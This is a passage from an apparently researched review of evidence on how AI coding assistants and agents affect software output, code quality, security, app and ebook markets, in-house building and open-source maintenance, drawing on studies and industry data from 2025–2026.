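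The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small pilots took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences in a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that have adopted AI with changes at firms that have not yet adopted it. The comparison is fair if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

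Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These figures are much lower than those for GitHub developers, at least partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely open the tool.

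Chen and Stratton measured delivered software by counting completed entries in Jira, a program teams use to list their work. A team closes an "issue" when the code for it goes into use, and an "epic" when a whole project or feature is done. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by enough to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, which would hide a real gain, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

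They attribute the lost gain from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. That larger share suggests that reviewers weren't just handling more changes. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI also changes the quality of the code submitted for review, so each change can take more of a reviewer's time while the number of changes also rises. These results don't show whether the code that passes review is worse.

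One company dealt with the same problem by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The paper's main estimate is that AI use raised the number of pull requests by 46 per cent. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users of AI, so the researchers could not separate it from the effects of other changes at the firm.

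The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

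Their data do allow a rough estimate of cost, which the first link of the hypothesis concerns. The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but only to about $19. If a developer costs the firm $15,000 a month, each pull request cost about $710 in early 2025 and about $360 in April 2026, including the Claude fees. If only the 46 per cent is attributed to AI, the later figure is about $510. In either case, the AI fees offset only a small part of the saving.

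So a code change has probably become cheaper, at least at a firm this keen on AI. The saving may be much smaller for older software. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in repositories the firm had created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Pull requests also seem to grow faster than delivered features at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. Where that happens, the cost of a finished feature falls by less than the cost of a pull request.

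Chen and Stratton also looked for effects on jobs and found none. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so their data are compatible with a 10 per cent cut in engineering jobs. Hiring can also change while headcount stays stable. Raymond and Dillon estimate that GitHub Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 per cent at firms that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review, without changing the number of technical staff.

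### New apps and their users

App store figures show whether the extra software reaches the public. The number of new apps released each year in Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower published by The Information. It then rose by 30 per cent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers added 235,800 apps, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Sensor Tower estimates reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) put the half-year total at about 560,000, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter.

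App downloads grew by only 3 per cent in 2025 and 2 per cent so far in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). It also reports that people with little or no coding experience are behind most of the surge in new apps. That may be one reason the number of new apps has grown so much faster than releases by GitHub developers, since Demirer and colleagues studied people who already wrote code and left out tools aimed at beginners.

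Total downloads include old apps, so they don't show how new ones are doing. Demirer and colleagues looked at new apps separately in four marketplaces. In the App Store, monthly additions rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly additions to Google Play, the main store for Android phones, fell from more than 120,000 in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

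They then added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months, measured by ratings on the App Store and installations on Android and Chrome. Between 2024 and 2025 these totals stayed roughly flat on the App Store and Google Play and continued to decline on Chrome, though they should have grown if the extra apps had found users. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent, and there was a smaller increase on Android.

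Demirer and colleagues offer two interpretations, and their data aren't enough to decide between them. The first is that the extra apps aren't very good. AI has made it easy to write and publish an app, but testing it, polishing it and adapting it to what people want still take human work. People may also publish ideas that never had much chance because the code is easy to produce. The second is that the apps are as good as before but users don't find them, because search rankings, recommendations and people's attention don't expand with the number of apps. If the problem is quality, better agents could eventually produce apps that people want. If it is attention, they would mostly add to the competition, as in Catovic's model, where producers compete for a fixed amount of attention.

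Demirer and colleagues argue that the rising share of apps without an audience rules out a benefit from variety, in which people switch to new apps that suit them better while total use stays the same. That seems too strong, because the number of successful apps can grow even as the success rate falls. Sensor Tower's counts imply about 128,000 new App Store apps in the first quarter of 2025. If 21 per cent of those reached ten ratings, and 14 per cent of the 235,800 new apps a year later did, the number with at least a small audience rose from about 27,000 to 33,000. This estimate is approximate and mixes two sources, but it means some users may have found an app that suits them better.

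The flat totals are evidence against one version of the race to the bottom, in which new apps take business from old ones. That can happen only if people use the new apps, and today's larger groups of new apps get no more total use than smaller groups did before. Most of the additional apps therefore put little pressure on established producers, at least in their first three months. The few that succeed could still put pressure on them, and an app can take longer than three months to catch on.

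People are also spending more on apps, even though downloads are nearly flat. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Worldwide revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6 per cent from a year earlier, to $24.4 billion, while revenue from mobile games fell 4.5 per cent, to $19.2 billion, so the total grew by about 5 per cent. Most of the growth came from generative AI apps, so it doesn't show that the typical new app is finding customers.

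### Software that the counts miss

Most of these measurements end in the spring of 2026, and agents have improved since. The effect of Claude Code on its earliest adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which Demirer and colleagues take as evidence that better models drive the gains. A separate study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after the same release, but few of the developers in it were still working without AI by then, which left little basis for comparison. It found instead that output rose with how much a developer had already used AI. Whether the gains come from better models or from accumulated use, today's effects are probably larger than the published ones.

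A bigger gap is software that is never made public. The public records that Demirer and colleagues used included only 24 per cent of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. Chen and Stratton observe private work, but only at firms that pay for software to track their engineering teams, and a count of finished issues doesn't measure what the work was worth. Marketplace figures also leave out most business software and anything people use through an ordinary website.

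No source covers programs that people ask an agent to write for their own workplace, such as one a hotel manager uses to plan the cleaning rota. The staff may use such a program every day, even though it isn't listed in an app store, reviewed by an engineer or rated by anyone. If such programs are common, AI has added more useful software than the published figures show. Some will meet needs too small for any vendor to serve, while others will only replace a subscription.

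## Is the code itself getting worse?

Programmers copy more code than before AI tools spread, and they spend less time tidying up old code. Projects that adopted an early coding agent also became more complicated. It is much less clear that the code has become harder to work with, or that it has more faults for its size. This matters for the last link of the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis, because buyers see the inside of a program least.

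### Four kinds of quality

A defect is a fault that makes a program do the wrong thing. A security flaw lets somebody misuse the program, and may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it. Duplicated code appears in more than one place. Maintainability is how easily programmers can change the code later, and technical debt is the extra work that badly built code will cause them.

| | How researchers measure it | What the measure misses |
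|---|---|---|
| Defects | Bug reports, failed tests, releases that a team has to undo | Faults that no user has reported and no test looks for |
| Security flaws | Automatic scanners, expert review | Design mistakes, such as a rule that lets one guest open another's booking; scanners also raise false alarms |
| Duplication | Programs that search for repeated blocks of lines | The same logic written again in different words |
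| Maintainability | Complexity scores, or the time a programmer needs for a later change | Scores only approximate how hard people find the code; timed experiments use small programs |

Duplication makes bugs harder to fix. Suppose the hotel-booking website works out the number of nights in a stay by dividing the hours by 24 and rounding down. When the clocks go forward, a stay from Saturday noon to Monday noon lasts 47 hours, so the guest pays for one night instead of two. If the whole site uses one function for this calculation, a programmer only has to fix it once. But if somebody has pasted it into the code for bookings, date changes, invoices, refunds and staff reports, the programmer has to find and fix all five copies. If they miss the one in the refund code, the site will charge the guest for two nights but refund only one.

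### Copied code

The most widely quoted duplication figures come from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports GitClear's latest study, done with the software company GitKraken, of 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. Duplication, defined as the repetition of five or more meaningful lines in a row, rose 81 per cent compared with the period before AI. Moved code fell by 70 per cent. Lines typically move when a programmer moves a calculation from one page to somewhere the whole program can use it, so the fall suggests that programmers are reusing less code. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74 per cent.

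GitClear benefits commercially if companies worry about their code. The study shows what changed as AI spread, but it doesn't compare similar projects with and without AI, which would be stronger evidence. The decline in moved code also goes back further. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background*, moved code fell from 25 per cent of changes in 2021 to less than 10 per cent in its 2025 report, while copied code rose from 8 to 18 per cent.

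GitClear finds AI assistance in only a quarter of commits. If all commits were the same size and AI caused the whole 81 per cent rise in duplication, the AI-assisted commits would need to contain about four times as much of it as the rest. That is possible, since agents write long changes. But GitClear may miss a lot of AI use, and programmers' own habits may have changed.

Agents could also make duplicated code less of a problem. An agent can search the whole codebase in a minute for the fifth copy of the nights calculation, which a person might overlook. The search is harder when the copies no longer match, which worries GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding. He describes codebases with five implementations of the same thing that are "similar yet different".

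### Complexity

The best causal evidence concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects whose developers had saved a Cursor settings file, and took the file's date as the date of adoption. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matched them with 1,380 projects that never adopted it but used the same programming language and had been about as active in the preceding months, then ran a difference-in-differences comparison with data up to August 2025.

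They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It lists possible bugs, security problems and maintenance problems. It also gives the code a complexity score, which is higher when the code is harder to follow, for example because it has many conditions nested inside one another.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
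| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings | +30% |
| Complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. The gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Much of the damage came from the amount of code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and the increase in complexity shrank to about 9 per cent. Their estimates imply that a project that doubles in size gets about 80 per cent more warnings, whoever writes the code.

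Users can encounter more faults even if the rate of faults per line stays constant. If an agent writes 300 lines for a feature that a person would have written in 100, the same rate gives that feature three times as many faults. Figures from Demirer and colleagues suggest that agents write far more code for each release, although some of the extra lines may be tests or comments.

The study found no clear rise in duplication, unlike GitClear, but the two measure duplication differently. SonarQube usually counts a duplicate only when at least ten statements repeat, whereas GitClear's threshold is five lines. SonarQube also examines the whole codebase, including code written before Cursor arrived, while GitClear examines only new changes. A large rise in copying among new changes may therefore take years to show up in SonarQube's total.

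He and his colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow later work. But complexity rose by only 42 per cent, and it would have had to at least triple to cancel the speed gain from Cursor. They suspect that many developers tried the tool enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it.

### Does the next programmer suffer?

Complexity scores matter only if they predict trouble for people who change the code later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for such trouble directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 39 developers added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and 37 did so without one. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

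The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The quality of the code they produced did not differ significantly either. There was no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to maintain, but a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, which would be a delay of about a fifth.

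Some of the first-phase programs were very long. One developer pushed the AI to do as much as it could and added 10,788 lines, about 90 per cent of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. Another added 3,094 lines. These two programs got the highest quality scores of the first phase on CodeHealth, a scale that penalises patterns known to confuse programmers. The score measures average readability, so a program can score well even if its length makes it slow to read. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

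Borg and colleagues and the Cursor study may both be right. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same small task and examined one later change. In the open-source projects in the Cursor study, developers could build as much as they liked for months, so complexity had time to accumulate. The experiment also took place in late 2024, and participants mostly used autocomplete and chatbots. None handed the entire task to an agent.

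### Failures after release

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software workers each year about how fast and how reliably their teams release software. In the 2024 survey, according to TechTarget, each 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5 per cent fall in the amount of software delivered. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI use was now associated with more software delivered, but still with less stable releases.

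According to estimates quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, the same survey found that people who use AI more also report better code. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because each change may look cleaner while the team makes more changes than it can test. But the results rest on people's judgements of their own work, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ from others in ways a survey cannot capture.

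DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a sample calculation in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 per cent. This rise is an assumption, not a measurement (InfoQ, 2026), but it shows how volume and failure rates combine. A team that makes 1,000 changes a year with a 5 per cent failure rate has 50 failures. If AI doubles the number of changes and the rate rises to 6 per cent, the team has 120.

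Company records from another vendor show a similar pattern. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives 2026 figures for 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer rose 54 per cent and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Completed epics (whole projects or features) rose 66 per cent per developer, so there were slightly fewer bugs per epic. But Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in epics at the firms they studied, and if their result is closer to the truth, bugs per epic went up.

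Defect counts also miss defects that nobody notices. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six leading models 40 statistical programming tasks. Agents that could run and revise their scripts succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for chatbots that only wrote a script. The agents eliminated nearly all the failures in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent failures, in which it runs normally and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures were silent.

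GitClear reports a similar pattern in ordinary software, where code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause became 47 per cent more common. On the booking site, such code might show the guest a confirmation page even though the payment failed, and a test that only checks for crashes would still pass.

### Security

Security is the aspect of software that buyers are least able to judge, and the direct comparisons of code written with and without AI are old. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that developers with AI help had up to a 67 per cent probability of introducing exploitable flaws, compared with 27 per cent for developers without it. That finding dates from around early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Earlier controlled experiments on security had mixed results, according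 to He and colleagues. Their own results are more recent, but they use SonarQube warnings, which combine security problems with other kinds. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether a line of code from a late-2026 agent is more or less secure than a line from a competent person.

The amount of code also affects security. If agents made half as many security mistakes per line but a company released three times as much code, its software would have 50 per cent more security flaws, and an attacker may need only one.

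AI can also make code much more secure than people usually do. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made the proof impossible. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

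A test of the nights calculation tries a few stays and checks the answers, while such a proof shows that a stated property holds for every input within the stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often get in through memory errors, in which a program reads or overwrites memory it shouldn't touch.

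People could already write proofs like these, but rarely thought them worth the effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, vendors could offer evidence of security that buyers can check, which would weaken the "lemons" problem that Akerlof described. But a program proved free of memory errors can still charge for the wrong number of nights. Somebody also has to state the right property to prove, which for the booking site means knowing who should be allowed to see which booking.

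### Do these findings still hold?

The two most careful studies describe tools that are now old, and agents have since taken over much more of the work. Agents opened over 40 per cent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

Recent figures suggest that some of the problems have eased. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed 22 million automated runs that built and tested software in August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in the company's newsletter, reports that the main versions of programs now pass these checks more often, after the pass rate fell to a five-year low, and that developers repair them sooner when they break. Teams are running more checks than before, so laxer testing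 probably doesn't explain the improvement. GitClear's duplication figure is still rising, but more slowly than before.

Developers' own reports are less reassuring. Engineering Enablement (2026), a newsletter from the analytics company DX, compares the first two quarters of 2026 at more than 500 companies. The score for how easy code is to understand and change rose by 3.8 per cent, while developers' confidence that their changes wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1 per cent. The two scores used to move together. One plausible reason is that agents write tidy code that nobody on the team knows well, though loss of skill among programmers could have the same effect.

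Repeating the Cursor comparison with today's agents would help, but projects that use no AI are becoming scarce, and those that remain are probably unusual. Complexity scores may also be becoming less meaningful, because they were designed for human readers, and code that is hard for a person to follow may not be hard for an agent. The old finding that AI code often fails its tests looks out of date, but the finding that more code means more maintenance probably still holds, because it depends more on the amount of code than on how good the model is.

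### Tools, inexperienced users or managers?

The tools are partly responsible. He and colleagues found that complexity still rose 9 per cent after they allowed for project size, which suggests that the tools, or the way people use them, add complexity. Suppressed errors and silent failures fit the same explanation, since a model built to satisfy requests tends to produce code that runs. Better models and automatic reviewers can reduce these faults, and seem to be doing so.

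Inexperienced users are a weaker explanation for the results so far. The Cursor study left out projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, to exclude toy projects and coursework. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger where Cursor users made most of the commits. GitClear found that the heaviest AI users write four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, partly because strong developers use AI most. They also produce nine times as much churn, code that somebody soon rewrites or deletes. Experience may still matter a lot. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, the original developer's skill had a larger estimated effect on the next developer's speed than AI did, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The studies also provide little evidence about the newcomers who build many of the new apps, and their code is probably worse.

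Managers have the most control over the volume of code. Harding told LeadDev that maintainability will keep declining if companies measure productivity by commits or lines added. At the firm described earlier that set a target of doubling its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as the number grew. Nobody measured whether its code got worse, so the case is suggestive at best. Volume can also grow without a manager demanding it, as it did in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, many of which had only a few contributors.

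DORA's explanation fits most of this evidence. When Google Cloud announced the 2025 results, it said that more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong automated tests, good version control and quick feedback. The likeliest main cause of any decline is therefore that companies let output grow faster than their checks, though the way the tools write code adds to it. Some companies have responded. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. Many others would struggle to tell whether they need to make such changes. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries in 2025 and found that most saw gains in quality from AI, but that most of their teams had no objective measure of it.

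## Are cheap copies crowding out good software?

There is little sign so far that copies are driving good software off the market. Copycat apps are common, but most new apps have few users, and American companies still spend far more on buying software than on building their own. The evidence of harm is stronger for open source, the freely shared code that much other software depends on. Some of its maintainers are losing contact with their users, and many spend hours sorting through low-value AI-written contributions.

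### Copycat apps

TechSpot reports that many social media users complain about AI-generated clones that look and work like poor imitations of established apps. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company's reviewers examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, including more than 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or otherwise misleading users. Those 371,000 were about 4 per cent of submissions, but Apple doesn't say how many were copies, and the figure leaves out any copies that passed review.

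Apple says its review process has kept up with the surge in submissions, and told The New York Times that it approves 90 per cent of apps within 48 hours. Developers have complained on its forums that approval takes much longer than it used to. Both may be right, since the other tenth of the new apps in the first half of 2026 would be about 56,000. But fast approval doesn't show that the reviews are good. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had first looked like ordinary games or utilities and were then changed to commit fraud.

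A count of copies doesn't show whether users are worse off. A copy that nobody installs does users almost no harm, and a copy that people choose may be cheaper than the original or suit them better. Bruno, for example, is an open-source alternative to Postman, a tool for testing how programs communicate. Malo and colleagues found that in 2026 Bruno was installed 54 per cent as often as Postman through Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software. Postman's installations had more than doubled since 2019. Bruno is older than ChatGPT, so AI didn't create it, but it shows that an imitation can succeed while the original keeps growing.

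Copies harm users who mistake them for the original or whose data they leak. They also do harm if they leave the original's developer with too little income to keep improving it. To find out how often that happens, researchers could compare apps that attracted many copies with similar apps that attracted few, to see whether the first group lost more users or received fewer updates.

Copying a large product well is still hard. In the autumn of 2026, the open-source Craft project set out to reimplement twelve programs, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, with an AI credited on at least 61 per cent of the commits. But in its own roadmaps, the project gives the twelve applications a median rating of 50 per cent ready for real work.

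### The flood of books

Amazon's ebook market provides better evidence on whether a flood of cheap products hurts customers. As with apps, almost anyone can publish an ebook, and most find few readers. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) sampled about 330,000 of the 10 million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They measured quality by how many readers had rated a book, adjusted for its age, because the number of ratings closely tracks sales. New titles rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. An AI detector found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but some in more than half of those released in 2025.

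Average quality fell, mainly because the AI books were less popular. On average, they received about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. But the number of good books can rise even as average quality falls. If 100 out of 1,000 new books are worth reading one year and 150 out of 3,000 a few years later, the share has halved but readers have 50 more good books. Reimers and Waldfogel found something like this in the middle of the market. In categories where releases grew faster, the 700th-best new title of the month improved more, but they found no such improvement among the top 200.

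They also estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from books beyond what they pay. AI books raised it by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how similar readers find different books.

The positive estimate is weak evidence that readers gained, because the method could not have produced a negative one. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the actual choice of books with the same choice minus the AI books, and in their demand model an extra option can never make buyers worse off. The model leaves out the time readers spend sifting through bad books. The estimate has also varied widely. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel used a different comparison and put the gain at between a quarter and a half. The abstract of a retitled version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*,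 describes the gain only as modest. The result depends heavily on the number of books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary of an earlier version, reports that consumer surplus would have fallen by 13 per cent if authors had published as many books as before at the new, lower average quality.

Much of the quality gap comes from who uses AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 35–40 per cent of its original size. Authors who were already publishing before the AI boom have released more books since, so the newcomers haven't driven them out.

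Authors may be earning less from each book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) follows 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, novels with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 12 per cent of copies sold. The number of titles grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew 7-fold, and revenue per book fell in most genres. The gap between those growth figures exaggerates the effect of AI, because the sample starts with almost no books and keeps counting old titles after most of their sales are over. Books without AI text lost the most places in the top sales ranks in genres where AI had spread furthest, which is better evidence of crowding out.

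Buyers can gain even when existing producers lose. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images in an image marketplace crowded out other images, but the quality and variety of images sold went up.

Bad software can do more harm than bad books. A reader can try a chapter first and loses at most an evening to a bad novel, while a faulty booking system can leak thousands of guests' card details. Even good software needs somebody to maintain it. The book studies therefore make it plausible, but don't show, that an influx of poor apps leaves users slightly better off.

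### Building instead of buying

A company can also have an agent build a tool instead of buying one. This duplicates effort, because many companies build much the same thing, but each may get a tool that fits its work better.

Suppose 100 hotels each need a program to plan the cleaning rota. A vendor could build one for 20,000 and serve them all, or 200 per hotel. If each hotel has an agent build its own for 1,000, they spend 100,000 in total. The extra 80,000 is worth spending only if the average hotel values the better fit at more than 800. But each hotel compares that 1,000 with the vendor's price, not the vendor's cost. If the vendor charges 1,500, a hotel saves money by building its own program even if it is no better, and the duplicated work is wasted. The vendor may respond by cutting its price, which would benefit the hotels that still buy.

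It is unclear how much of this is happening. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build an equivalent in-house. The survey doesn't show how much money vendors lost or whether anyone still uses the replacements. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, only 18.6 per cent of those who build software for their own organisation said they were replacing a paid vendor. Most were building small scripts or internal tools for their team, and some of these probably do jobs that nobody would have bought software for.

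National figures show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Software that American firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 per cent of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3 per cent in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent. These figures could easily miss a change, because statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much with agents, measured investment stays the same. The figures also end before the most capable agents arrived.

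The cost of keeping a tool running may limit how often companies build their own software instead of buying it. The software company Lucid compared commercial products for researching customer accounts, then built a tool called Archie around its own data. In its published account, Lucid mentions usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance, all of which a vendor would normally spread across many customers.

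### How AI could shrink open source

Both copies and in-house tools usually rely on open-source packages. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 paper by the economists Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann, models what happens to these packages when people have agents build their software.

In the model, a developer first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be. Once it is finished, the developer learns its quality and shares it only if it will attract enough users to justify the further cost of sharing. Better packages attract more users, and each user who deals directly with the project brings the developer some reward, such as sales of paid extras or a better reputation. Developers keep starting projects until the expected reward just covers the cost.

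AI makes existing packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new ones. But an agent may also choose a package, read its documentation and write the code that uses it without the user ever visiting the project's website, in which case the package's developer gets no reward for the additional user.

The second effect is much larger with the values Koren and colleagues consider most realistic. If 70 per cent of use goes through AI, packages become about 49 per cent more productive to use. But in the model, existing software makes up only a third of what goes into a new package and human labour makes up the rest, so the cost of building one falls by only about 12 per cent. The average reward per user falls by 70 per cent. Fewer developers therefore find it worthwhile to build or share packages, which leaves later developers with less to build on.

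The outcome is much more favourable in the benchmark case, where professional developers build with AI but the users of their packages still deal with the projects directly. The reward per user doesn't change, so cheaper development leads to more and better projects. The number of shared packages stays the same, because the extra projects compete for the same users and the weakest are no longer worth sharing. The table applies the model's formulas to both cases.

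| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | 70% of all use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

As many projects would start as before only if the average reward per user fell by no more than 11 per cent. If developers' income depended entirely on use, people who work through AI would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users do. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pay developers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians.

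Their example is Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its makers sell extras, which people often discover through the documentation. Traffic to the documentation fell by about 40 per cent and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Revenue fell twice as much as traffic, so the loss of readers probably doesn't explain the whole drop. An agent that can design a page on request also competes with the extras.

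The model probably exaggerates the danger because it assumes that AI makes packages easier to use but does not reduce the cost of the human labour needed to create them. According to the model's formulas, if that cost fell by about 84 per cent, developers would start as many projects as they did before AI. They would share 70 per cent fewer packages, but these would be so much better that users would be about as well off as before. A fall of that size seemed far-fetched when agents wrote a quarter of the code, but it is less so now. The labour cost of design and maintenance would have to fall too, though, not only that of typing code.

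### Replies and later evidence

Some developers reject the idea that AI has made open source pointless. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, argues that copying open-source code was always free, so its value must have come from other things: the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the freedom to fix it, the community, a hosted version for people who don't want to run it themselves, and the maintainers' knowledge of the problem. This is a good answer to the fear of copies, which was one reason for developers to consider hiding their code, but a weaker answer to Koren and colleagues, because a project loses its community and paying customers when people use it through agents.

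Evidence since the model appeared supports half of it. The press article *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes experiments by Koren's team with six coding models. Packages that the coding models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Probabl's *Data deep dive #1* reports more than 2 billion downloads in a year for scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, up 93 per cent on the year before. Download counts include automatic downloads, so they don't measure how many people use a package.

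People also ask each other fewer questions. According to Malo and colleagues, new questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI isn't responsible for all of it.

The other half of the prediction, that developers will share less, has not come true so far. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, grew by 1 per cent a year between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, and by 23 per cent a year afterwards. For Rust, annual growth rose from 19 to 123 per cent. Many of these packages may be of little use, but the acceleration remained when the researchers left out Python packages without a second release within 90 days. Socket's *AI has taken over open source*, which counts only JavaScript packages with at least 100 downloads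 a week, reports a sharp change in January 2026, when it says AI tools began to drive the creation of new packages.

These figures suggest that the fall in cost has mattered more so far, but they don't refute the model, which describes where the market ends up after developers have adjusted to lower rewards. There is also little sign that the flood of new software has changed who succeeds. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found that some developers consistently produce more successful packages than others, and that this advantage was about as important after ChatGPT's release as before, though the margin of error is wide.

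### AI contributions that maintainers don't want

An open-source project also depends on outsiders who report faults and send in repairs. AI has made it easy to produce a plausible report or pull request, but somebody still has to check each one. The best-known case is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, whose maintainers used to pay people who found security flaws. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, report that about one submission in six used to be valid, but that this fell to one in twenty or thirty after AI-written reports arrived. The maintainers ended the payments in January 2026.

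*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, treats curl's decision as confirmation of the model by Koren and colleagues, but curl seems to have had a different problem. In the model, projects suffer because users stop getting in touch, whereas curl heard from too many people who had nothing useful to report.
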